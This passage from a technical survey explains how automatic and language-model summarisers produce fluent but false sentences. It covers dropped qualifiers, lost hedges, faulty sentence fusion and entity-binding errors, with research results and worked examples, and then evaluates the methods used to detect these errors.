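Another of their examples is a fluent sentence from the summary of a football preview. The preview described a team at the bottom of the table that "continue to fight for Barclays Premier League survival", which the summary shortened to "fight for survival". Both deletions pass the natural-logic test, because a team that continues to fight is fighting, and survival in the league is a kind of survival. But a reader who doesn't follow football might think the club was about to close, when it was only trying to avoid relegation. One of the three annotators flagged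 the sentence, while the other two relied on background knowledge to interpret it. A deletion can therefore pass the test and still suggest something false.

A fluent but false sentence usually does more harm than an ungrammatical one, because readers have no reason to check it against the article and may repeat the claim to others.

To avoid broken sentences, Angeli and colleagues combined their logical rules with a grammar check, which keeps the program from shortening "Obama signed the bill on Sunday" to "Obama signed on Sunday". The program estimates how often an object or a prepositional phrase occurs in a given context, and scores its deletion as

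$$s = 1 - \min\left(1, \frac{p}{K}\right)$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability and *K* is one third. If "signed" has an object in at least a third of similar contexts, the score for deleting the object is zero. A phrase that occurs in a tenth of those contexts scores 0.7, so the program is much more likely to delete it.

This makes sense for grammar, because the words that usually accompany a verb are often necessary. But most sentences contain no "unless" clause, so a frequency rule would treat the condition in the Reyes story as easy to remove.

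### "Netanyahu arrested"

False notifications on iPhones brought the problem to public attention in late 2024. On 21 November, Apple Intelligence combined three New York Times articles in one notification, part of which read "Netanyahu arrested". According to the BBC (2024), the article summarised in that part was about the International Criminal Court issuing an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. The BBC was unable to independently verify the screenshot of the notification.

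A warrant authorises an arrest but does not mean that one has taken place. Dropping "warrant", like dropping "plans to", makes the sentence say that the event happened. "Netanyahu arrest warrant" would have been accurate and only one word longer.

In December, days after Apple's notification summary feature launched in the UK, a notification attributed to BBC News included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested after the murder of health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The same notification accurately summarised news from Syria and South Korea. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment. The BBC's report does not explain the error, so it is unclear whether dropped words contributed to it.

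In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, Willison (2024) argued that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. On 16 January 2025, Apple disabled the summaries for news apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, according to reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 861*. It also put the remaining notification summaries in italics to set them apart.

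The news summaries returned in iOS 26 in September 2025. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* describes a red warning shown when users first turn them on and a footer reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Its writer had noticed about one inaccurate summary a week in iOS 18, across all apps, and could not recall any in iOS 26. This is weak evidence of improvement, because it is one person's impression and fluent errors are easy to miss without opening the article.

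### From a sample to everyone

Scientific claims often depend on words that limit them to the people studied. Suppose a paper reports that "patients in the trial improved", and a summary says "patients improve". Deleting "in the trial" is safe if "patients" means some patients, but unsafe if it means patients in general, for the same reason as with "every". The natural-logic test cannot determine which applies, because the summary is what linguists call a generic, a statement that does not specify how many members of a group it covers.

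Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how often language models widen claims in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, based on 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates are now historical. Two experts checked each text for three kinds of broad conclusion:

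- generics, such as a claim about "adults" where the source specifies a share of them
- results in the present tense, as in "the drug lowers blood pressure" instead of "lowered"
- recommendations, such as "doctors should consider the drug"

Only the first change necessarily involves a missing quantity or limit, and it was the most common. In one example, the source reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

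The researchers used 100 medical abstracts to compare a simple request for a summary with one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. Twenty percent of the original abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the percentage of summaries that did.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
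| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The request for accuracy made matters worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers do not know why.

They also report that six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to draw broad conclusions, and that the three Claude models were not. But the difference between the groups can be small. With the simple request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 40% and ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, reached 41%. Their p-values were 0.064 and 0.047, both above the 0.025 threshold that the researchers set to allow for multiple tests.

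Experts had already summarised the full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, so the models could be compared with human writers. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, the same odds ratio would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries contained one.

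Some broad conclusions in the study are not serious errors. If a paper reports that an infection "was frequent" and the summary says that it "is common", the change counts as a broad conclusion, but many readers would accept it. Still, participants in *Generics in science communication* (2026) judged findings to apply more widely when they were stated as generics than when they were in the past tense or hedged with words such as "might".

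### Hedges in newer models

Studies from 2026 have focused on hedges, the words that show how sure a writer is. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b summarise 1,200 clinical documents for a clinician taking over a patient's care. The documents contained 9,184 labelled findings, such as "possible pneumonia".

About half of the findings appeared in the summaries. Of these, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, 38% to 42% lost their qualifying words and became definite statements, and about 2% became less certain. These rates cover denials such as "negative for pneumonia" as well as hedges, and denials made up 35% of the labelled findings. A program assigned the labels, and two authors judged only 82% of a sample to be correct.

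Misunderstanding does not seem to be the models' main difficulty. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash individual passages and asked how certain each finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of models and tasks. In the main tests, models rewrote single sentences, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. Its judgements matched the human annotators' consensus better than the average annotator's did.

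Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty when rewriting scientific findings as news. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the expressed certainty in 75% of its sentences and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 in 56%, but GPT-5.4-nano changed it in 44% and the larger GPT-5.4 in 46%. In news reports of the same findings by human writers, the certainty changed in 24% of sentences, although those writers had not been asked to preserve the original meaning.

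The researchers also had five models summarise, paraphrase and simplify 500 whole abstracts. Across these tasks, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the source. Depending on the model, it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. People have not yet fully validated the matching method, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences.

Shortening a text removes some kinds of hedge more than others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, summaries had a lower rate of conversational hedges than the transcripts and a lower rate of hedges overall, but a higher rate of formal hedges.

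Losses can also build up when a model rewrites its own output. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

It is unclear whether less random decoding helps. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 because the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0, increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%. The studies used different tasks and measured different things, so both results may be right.

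Telling the model exactly what to preserve seems to help more than a general request for accuracy. When Du and colleagues told models to rely only on the source and keep hedged statements hedged, the share of findings with the right level of certainty rose to between 56% and 63%. In Belem and colleagues' tests, an instruction to preserve certainty made increases in certainty about as rare as decreases. The certainty of around 40% of the sentences still changed, so the instruction corrected the models' overall bias towards certainty more than it prevented individual errors.

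## How do clauses from different places become one false sentence?

A summariser can copy every part correctly and still merge the parts into a false sentence, whereas an omission distorts a single source statement. Merging sentences, or fusion, is a normal part of summarising. *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2019) estimated that 32% of the sentences in CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries draw on more than one source sentence. The five summarisers studied fused less often, in 1% to 24% of their sentences, but got it wrong far more often.

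### What makes a fusion legitimate

Writers can usually join two sentences when both refer to the same person, thing or event. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2020) calls such a link a point of correspondence and distinguishes five types.

| Type of link | Expressions that correspond |
|---|---|
| Pronoun | "the bodies" and "they" |
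| Name | "Johnny Kemp" and "the singer" |
| Common noun | "five women and one man" and "six of her elderly patients" |
| Repetition | "Felix" and "Felix" |
| Event | "died" and "drowned" |

The researchers took human-written summary sentences from CNN/DailyMail and used a program to find the two source sentences closest in wording to each one. Crowd workers rejected 28% of these candidates because they weren't real fusions, then marked the links in the rest. The resulting dataset contains 1,599 fusions.

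Only 6.5% of the sentence pairs had no point of correspondence. These typically described one event after another, such as two men speaking and then one of them running away. But only 38% of the links involved a shared word, so a summariser that relies on repeated wording will miss most of them. The three coreference programs tested also missed most of the links, finding between 20% and 26% overall and about 3% of those between events.

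In the Reyes story, "Her" links the sentence about the fraud charge to Anna Reyes. That link justifies writing "Anna Reyes, whose deputy was charged with fraud in March, resigned on Monday", but not "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March", which treats Reyes and her deputy as the same person.

Two of the false merges that Lebanoff and colleagues print contain this mistake. In one article, the actor Robert Downey Jr. walks out of an interview after a journalist asks about his politics and his past. In a pointer-generator's summary, Downey "started asking personal questions about the actor's political beliefs". In another article, the actress Kim Richards refuses to leave when asked, and police later accuse her of kicking an officer. In a newer model's summary, she was accused of kicking "a police officer who refused to leave".

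The opposite mistake is to treat one thing as two. A summary of an article about propaganda stated that "ISIS is being used by the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria", although both names refer to the same group. Readers will probably notice this error, but not the one in the sentence about Richards.

Lux and colleagues give two further examples of what they call wrong combinations. In one, an article described the childcare company Kindercare as a "nationally-acclaimed education, care and resource provider" and reported that an employee named Schwab had taken leave. The summary applied the description to Schwab. Two of the three annotators missed the error, perhaps because all the words come from the article and Schwab does work in childcare.

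The other example concerns a video game in which players throw food at a girl who pops up from holes. According to the article, they have to hit her before she disappears again, and if they miss, she loses weight until she dies. In BertSum's summary, players must throw the food "before she dies". Merging two clauses about the same person can therefore still produce a false sentence if the summariser confuses the events, in this case her disappearance and her death.

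### One wrong step in a copying model

The pointer-generator shows how such a join can come about, because its copy mechanism makes part of the process visible. See and colleagues' formula for the probability of the next word *w* amounts to

$$P(w) = g\,V(w) + (1-g)\,A(w)$$

Here $V(w)$ is the word's probability in the vocabulary, and $A(w)$ is the attention weight on that word in the source, used as the probability of copying it. The model also calculates $g$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the vocabulary gets relative to copying.

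Suppose the model has just copied "Anna Reyes" from the first sentence of the Reyes story. The correct next word is "resigned", but part of the attention has moved to "was" in the sentence about Hale. The numbers below are made up, with $g$ set to 0.3.

| Next word | Vocabulary probability | Attention weight | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| resigned | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.26 |
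| was | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.38 |

After greedy decoding selects "was", attention at the next step may concentrate on the word that follows "was" in the source. If that word is "charged", with an attention weight of 0.9 and a vocabulary probability of 0.02, its combined probability is 0.64. The model can then copy "with fraud in March" in the same way, producing a summary in which the wrong woman is charged.

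Even if the attention did not favour Hale's sentence and both words had a weight of 0.40, "was" would still score higher, by 0.34 to 0.30, because it is a more common word. The formula also adds up the attention on every occurrence of a word in the source, and it has no term for whether the next word belongs to the person the model has just named.

See and colleagues found that $g$ averaged only 0.17 when the trained model wrote summaries, so the model mostly copied. But $g$ was highest at points of uncertainty, including the joins between copied fragments, so the vocabulary had the most influence there. This helps make the joins grammatical, which also makes false ones harder to notice.

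Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, looked at where the attention went when the model made such errors. It often jumped from the middle of one passage to another that contained the same word or punctuation mark. They call this the shunting effect, after the practice of switching trains between tracks. Three of their examples jump at different kinds of junction:

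- **A shared word.** An article reported that the video game Space Invaders was developed in Japan, and that UFOs were now a topic in "Japan's corridors of power". The summary had the game "developed in Japan's corridors of power".
- **A comma.** A news round-up mentioned Louisville, Kentucky, and later the protests over the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. The summary moved from the comma after "Kentucky" to the text about Brown, and so put the events in the wrong state.
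- **Closing quotation marks.** An article listed several hits by the blues singer B.B. King, including a collaboration with U2. The summary attached the collaboration to a different song.

The Space Invaders and B.B. King examples each draw on a single source sentence, so they are not strictly fusions, but the attention jumps in the same way.

Chawla and colleagues suggest a cause, though they did not test it directly. At any given step, the attention on a source word depends on how the encoder represents it. If two occurrences of "Japan" have nearly the same representation, they receive nearly the same attention, and the model may continue from either one. This would explain the jump in the Reyes example only if the encoder represented two different surnames alike, which is plausible for names in similar positions but is a further assumption.

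The jumps are often useful, since a good fusion needs them too. The researchers showed 100 summaries to three annotators, and a majority found factual errors in only eight. Some of those eight may not have been false merges.

To prevent bad jumps, the researchers used coreference software to tag every mention of a person or thing, along with the clause around it. The model then gave extra attention to words that shared a tag with the words it had just attended to. Annotators preferred the new summaries for factual correctness in 31 of the 100 cases, including seven of the eight with errors. This result is promising, but it rests on very few errors, and a summary preferred over a faulty one may still be wrong.

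The method would not help with the Reyes story, because tags can show that a clause mentions Reyes but not what part she plays in it. In "Her deputy, Maria Hale, was charged with fraud in March", "her" refers to Reyes, so the whole clause gets Reyes's tag as well as Hale's. "Resigned" and "was" would therefore each share one tag with "Anna Reyes" and receive the same boost.

### How often fusions are false

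Lebanoff and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers judge 600 sentences that a program had identified as fusions. Five summarisation systems had produced 500 of them, and the other 100 came from reference summaries. About four workers read each sentence with its article, judged whether it was faithful and grammatical, and chose the best description of how it combined its two source sentences.

The five systems were the pointer-generator, FAST-ABS-RL, Bottom-Up, Novel (which was trained with a reward for new wording) and DCA (which divides the source among several encoders). The last column below is each system's fusion rate multiplied by the share of its fusions that were unfaithful.

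| Writer | Fusions judged | Faithful | Grammatical | Share of all sentences that are fusions | Unfaithful fusions per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCA | 130 | 47.0% | 72.4% | 24.0% | 12.7 |
| Bottom-Up | 146 | 56.9% | 78.9% | 16.4% | 7.0 |
| Novel | 171 | 58.5% | 78.5% | 19.8% | 8.2 |
| FAST-ABS-RL | 16 | 69.0% | 77.6% | 0.8% | 0.3 |
| Pointer-generator | 37 | 76.9% | 84.6% | 6.4% | 1.5 |
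| Human references | 100 | 88.4% | 91.6% | 31.9% | 3.7 |

The study's headline rate of unfaithful fusions, 38.3%, is the unweighted average of the five systems' rates, so the 16 sentences from FAST-ABS-RL count as much as the 171 from Novel. If every sentence counts equally, the figure is about 43%.

Bottom-Up adds a component to the pointer-generator that first selects which source words the model may copy. This raised its ROUGE scores for overlap with the reference summaries, but its fusions were faithful 20 percentage points less often than the pointer-generator's. With only 37 fusions from the pointer-generator, the true gap could be from about 4 to 36 points. Lebanoff and colleagues suspect that Bottom-Up joined pieces that were each worth including but didn't belong together. It also fused more than twice as often, so if the gap is 20 points, it produced nearly five times as many false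 merges per sentence written.

The method of joining mattered even more than the system:

| Method | Example from the Reyes story | Faithful | Grammatical | Source sentences cover the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced concatenation | "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday and Maria Hale was charged with fraud." | 82.6% | 86.9% | 94.4% |
| Imbalanced concatenation | "Maria Hale was charged with fraud in March and denies it." | 69.4% | 80.3% | 84.6% |
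| Replacement | "Maria Hale denies the charge." | 53.1% | 82.0% | 77.6% |
| Other | "A fraud case has shaken the treasurer's office." | 25.2% | 68.2% | 27.0% |

Concatenation puts a continuous piece of one sentence next to a continuous piece of another. Replacement swaps a pronoun or description in one sentence for an expression from the other and, like pronoun repair, can pick the wrong person. Replacements were about as grammatical as concatenations, but only about half of them were faithful, so many of the unfaithful ones would have read well.

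The very low figure for "other" is less reliable. The interface highlighted the two source sentences that a program picked as the best match, but for these complex fusions the highlighted sentences covered the content only 27% of the time. Some workers may have rejected a sentence because they were looking at the wrong part of the article.

Lebanoff and colleagues describe agreement between the workers as relatively low, and the workers accepted only 88.4% of the human fusions. Some of the rejected human fusions may have been unfaithful. But if all of them were faithful, and workers rejected faithful system fusions just as often, the true share of unfaithful system fusions would be about 30% instead of 38.3%. All five systems also date from 2019 or earlier, so the ranking of the methods is probably a better guide to today's risks than the rates are.

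### Showing a model what corresponds

If summarisers fail because they miss points of correspondence, marking these points in the source should help. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2020) tested two ways of doing this with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One version put matching markers around corresponding expressions, such as "Maria Hale" and "She". The other reserved one of the model's attention components for these expressions, so that each could draw only on the others in its group.

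The researchers trained the models on about 107,000 pairs of source sentences and their fusions, then tested them on the human-marked dataset. For the second column of results, five crowd workers judged each of 200 fusions per model.

| Writer | Outputs that used both sentences | Fusions judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 38.7% | 63.6% |
| Transformer without links | 50.7% | 71.7% |
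| Transformer with markers | 55.8% | not judged |
| Transformer with a reserved attention component | 46.5% | 70.9% |
| Human references | – | 67.2% |

The markers made the model fuse more often, but ROUGE scores barely changed. The reserved component didn't make fusions more truthful, and the difference of 0.8 points is too small to be meaningful. Replacing the pointer-generator with a pretrained transformer brought a much larger gain of about eight points.

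Lebanoff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that modelling points of correspondence is crucial. Their results don't show that it is crucial for truthfulness, though the test may have been too weak to detect a benefit. The training links came from spaCy, one of the coreference programs that had found only about a fifth of the human-marked links. A model trained on such incomplete links may not learn to rely on them, even if it is given good ones at test time.

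The judgements may also have favoured copying. Human fusions scored lower than those from both transformers, although people wrote them with the full article in view. Only 21% of the three-word sequences in the human fusions appeared in the source sentences, compared with more than half for the transformers. The researchers suggest that the workers sometimes mistook rewording for falsehood, and that the human fusions occasionally contained facts from outside the source sentences.

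### How language models attach facts to people

Current language models have no separate copy mechanism like the pointer-generator's, but they still have to keep track of who did what, which is called binding here. Researchers mostly study binding with short artificial texts, because these let them control exactly which facts belong to whom. The findings below are therefore evidence about how a false merge could arise in a summary, but they support only inferences about how often or why this happens.

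According to *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), a model gives each person and that person's attribute a shared internal label, called a binding ID. In the Reyes story, this would mean one label for Reyes and her resignation and another for Hale and the charge. To state who was charged, the model finds the name with the same label as the charge. In the study, models kept the right pairs even when researchers swapped the internal representations of two attributes, so the lookup did not depend simply on the attributes' positions.

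Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found a more complicated picture in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The texts listed facts such as "Ann loves pie", and the models combined three ways of finding the answer to a question like "Who loves pie?":

- The positional mechanism looks for the answer at a certain place in the list, for example in the second statement.
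- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question, "pie", to find its partner.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer itself, "Ann".

The positional mechanism worked well at the start and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's behaviour, and its signal spread to neighbouring groups. The other two mechanisms were more exact and usually made up for this. But when up to 10,000 tokens of filler text separated the facts, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal blurred further.

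If summarisation works similarly, a model would be most likely to get facts wrong when they come from the middle of a long article that mentions many people, and it would most often confuse people from neighbouring sentences. Reyes and Hale do appear in neighbouring sentences, but a four-sentence text should be short enough for these mechanisms to handle easily. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction on real summaries.

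Facts can also change during a text. For example, Reyes is the treasurer until she resigns, and someone else may then replace her. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) identified a small group of attention components in Gemma and Llama models that carry such updates forward and use them when the model is asked about the person. If this process failed during summarisation, the summary could attach an old title or role to the wrong person.

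#### When the right link is there but unused

A model can give a wrong answer without having lost the right link. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each text paired eight names with eight tasks, followed by some random tokens and a question about one person's task. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers applied a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the model's internal state.

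Across 14 of the models, the probe recovered the correct task in about 32% of the wrong answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks. So the probe could sometimes still read the correct link when the model wrote the wrong one. The other two models, including Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 98% of the questions correctly, made too few errors to measure.

The researchers also used the probe to repair some errors. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the model's internal state towards the probe's answer. In a separate test with eight models, this raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, but it also spoiled 3% to 36% of the answers that had been right, depending on the model. In a summariser that is usually correct, the method could easily spoil more answers than it repairs.

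*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a simpler remedy, which is to restate the correct pair just before the question. On the paper's artificial tasks, models mostly failed by choosing the wrong candidate, even though a probe could often find the right one. Restating the pair raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. This fits with replacing pronouns with names before summarising, because each fact would then appear beside the name it belongs to. But restating the correct pair requires already knowing it, and the researchers explicitly do not extend their explanation to natural documents.

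#### Sentences that share an object

Some wordings are much harder than others. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models this text: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." They asked for details such as what Bob prepares (drinks). The word "food" has to be linked at once to Alice, who prepares it, and to Bob, who consumes it.

Most models were almost perfect when each fact was stated in its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food." On the difficult version, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and larger open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B regularly got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most capable models in the study, mostly succeeded. Newer models have since replaced both, so current frontier models should also handle this sentence structure easily.

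Bogdan and Lindsey offer an explanation for these failures. At the words describing one person, the model also stores information about the previous person, in what they call a prior-entity slot. In the main model they examined, this information helped with questions about order or conflict between people described consecutively. The model did not use it to answer direct questions about a person, even though a probe could recover the answer from the slot.

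News articles usually give facts in separate sentences, so this weakness may matter little for a first summary. It could matter more when a model summarises already condensed text. Good fusion produces compact sentences such as "Reyes denied and Hale admitted knowing about the payments", which a weaker model may misread when it summarises the text again. This is also an inference, since the study did not include summarising.

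In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside models as they summarised English news in other languages. Signs of errors emerged mostly in the later layers, at about the same depth as the translation and the summary. But the analysis counted a name or figure as invented only if it was missing from both the source and the reference summary, so the findings don't cover false merges. "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March" would pass as free of invention because the name and date both come from the source.

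### Merging across documents

Summarising several documents gives a model more chances to join clauses that don't belong together. Two reports may describe the same event in different words, or different events in similar words. Pronouns and descriptions in one document never refer to people introduced only in another, so the model has to work out which parts correspond without those links.

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) had five language models summarise the information on a given subtopic in sets of two to ten documents. Another model compared each point in a summary with a list of the points the summary should have contained. Depending on the model and the number of documents, 20% to 45% of the points in the news summaries matched nothing on the list. For summaries of conversations, the range was 52% to 75%.

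The researchers use the term "hallucinations" for these points, which is broader than its usual meaning. When they checked more than 700 points by hand, most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general, and such points can still be faithful to the documents. The study did not count false merges separately. It tested five models, all now old, and larger sets of documents did not produce many more unmatched points. Between two and ten documents, the rate changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

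In one test, the models had to report only information that appeared in more than one document. The share of unmatched points rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Belem and colleagues conclude that the models may have had trouble recognising what the documents shared. Such a model could also treat two similar events as one, but the data don't show whether this happened.

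People with the same name are a clearer source of confusion. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) collected 500 names that each belong to more than one person or thing on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. It showed that language models can write biographies in which the individual claims are true but belong to different people. If one article reports that Anna Reyes the treasurer resigned and another that Anna Reyes the swimmer won a medal, a combined summary might begin "Anna Reyes, who resigned as treasurer on Monday, has won a medal." The shared name looks like a point of correspondence, and a source supports each half of the sentence. The study tested biographies rather than news summaries, so it doesn't measure how often models make this error when summarising.

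## How well can people and programs detect these errors?

People miss many errors even when finding them is their only task. Annotators in the annotation studies often disagreed about whether a sentence was wrong at all, which suggested as much. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) measured this more clearly in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They took 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources, had a language model propose possible errors, then judged each proposal themselves and found errors in 128 of the summaries. Many of the errors they print are added details, such as a first name that the article doesn't give, so the figure does not show how often people overlook a false merge or a misdirected pronoun.

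A checklist seems to help people find errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed language models' answers to scholarly questions. Without a checklist, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of invented content. With one, five found invented citation details. The group was small, and the study did not cover summaries.

Programs can check far more summaries than people can, but each of the main automated methods misses some of the Reyes errors.

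### Counting shared words

The oldest automatic measures count the words or word sequences that two texts share. The table shows how many pairs of neighbouring words in each summary of the Reyes story also occur in the source.

| Summary | Faithful? | Word pairs found in the source |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday. She denies the charge." | No | 7 of 7 |
| "Reyes will not face charges." | No | 4 of 4 |
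| "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March." | No | 6 of 7 |
| "The treasurer has quit. Her deputy disputes an accusation of fraud." | Yes | 1 of 9 |

The three false summaries copy the source's wording, so they score higher than the only faithful one, which paraphrases. ROUGE normally compares a summary with a human-written reference instead of the source, but a false summary can still score well. If the reference were "Anna Reyes resigned on Monday. Maria Hale denies the charge", eight of the nine words in the first summary would match it.

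### Checking whether a sentence follows

An entailment checker is a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. FactCC, a checker from 2020, compares the article with one summary sentence at a time. "She denies the charge" is an exact copy of a source sentence, so taken alone it follows from the source. The error comes only from its position after a sentence about Reyes in the summary, and FactCC does not check those two sentences together.

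A checker given the whole summary has the full context but can more easily overlook a single error in a long text. As a compromise, *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* uses a language model to check windows of about 30 words. One-sentence windows did not always work better, because the model often reached wrong verdicts when pronouns were separated from their context.

An omission or a false merge can make a summary sentence wrong by itself. Neither "Reyes will not face charges" nor "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March" follows from the source. But both reuse its wording, so a classifier that has learned to treat shared wording as a sign of support may accept them.

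Dependency checkers apply the entailment test to smaller units. The best known, DAE, breaks a summary sentence into dependency arcs, which are grammatical links between pairs of words, and estimates whether the source supports each one. In "Anna Reyes was charged", an arc marks Reyes as the person charged. The source contains no such relation, so the check can detect the merge and locate it.

The omission is harder to detect this way. In "Reyes will not face charges", arcs connect "face" to "Reyes", "will", "not" and "charges", and the source contains all four arcs. The summary leaves out the condition, so no arc represents it. The copied pronoun can also pass the check, because "she" is the subject of "denies" in both the source and the summary.

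### Asking the same question twice

Question-answering checkers generate questions from the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. These made-up questions show how much depends on what the program asks:

| Summary sentence | Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She denies the charge." | What does she deny? | The charge | The charge |
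| "Reyes will not face charges." | Who will not face charges? | Reyes | Reyes |
| "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March." | When was Anna Reyes charged? | In March | In March |
| "Anna Reyes was charged with fraud in March." | Who was charged with fraud? | Anna Reyes | Maria Hale |

Only the last question exposes an error. The third question is based on the false merge, and a program that looks for a date near the word "charged" will find the same date in both texts. Peisakhovsky and colleagues point out that questions generated from a faulty summary can repeat its errors. In their example, the police investigate the company Philips after it sells 250,000 units on Amazon, but the summary states that they investigated Amazon. One possible question is when "someone" was investigated, and the answer is "Following Amazon's record number of sales". If that answer fails the comparison, it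 won't be clear whether the company, the timing or the record is wrong.

### Splitting a summary into claims

Many newer checkers split a text into short claims, then verify each claim and report the share that the evidence supports. This can locate an error more precisely, but the result depends on how the text is split.

The false merge "Anna Reyes, who was charged with fraud in March, resigned on Monday" can receive different scores depending on how a program splits it into claims. One program might produce two claims, one about the charge and one about the resignation, and score the sentence 50% because the source supports only one. Another might produce four: that Reyes was charged with fraud, that the charge came in March, that she resigned, and that the resignation was on Monday. The source supports three of these, so the score is 75%. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn against treating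 scores from different splitting methods as interchangeable.

A program cannot check a claim such as "She denies the charge" without deciding who "she" is, so many programs first rewrite such claims to stand alone, a step called decontextualisation. *DnDScore* (2024) prompts a language model to split a sentence into claims and then identify the people and things in each one, using only the surrounding paragraph. For the misleading Reyes summary, this should produce "Anna Reyes denies the charge", which the source does not support, so splitting can expose an error that a one-sentence check would miss.

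Replacing a pronoun with a name can also hide an error. The summary in the earlier example mentions Maria Hale's fraud charge, then the resignation of her boss, Reyes, and ends with "She denies the charge". If the program changes this to "Maria Hale denies the charge", the claim passes because the program checks only its own interpretation of "she", although many readers would take the word to mean Reyes.

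A sentence with a dangling pronoun may contain no claim that a program can check. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows the answer "Cannot be decontextualized" in place of a list of claims. This is better than guessing a name, but if the scoring program then skips the sentence, the dangling pronoun does not lower the summary's score.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes judging decontextualisation by its effect on the verdict, since people often disagree about how much context a claim needs. In the Reyes story, a program could replace "She" in "She denies the charge" with each woman's name and check both versions against the source. The source supports the claim about Hale but not the one about Reyes, so the choice of name changes the verdict and a person should look at the sentence. If both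 versions had the same verdict, the ambiguity would be harmless for fact-checking.

Splitting a summary into claims can also create the kind of omission that the checker should detect. Suppose a faithful summary reads "Reyes will not face charges unless new evidence emerges", and the program extracts the claim "Reyes will not face charges". Rejecting that claim would penalise a correct summary, but a checker that accepts it would also accept a summary that had dropped the condition.

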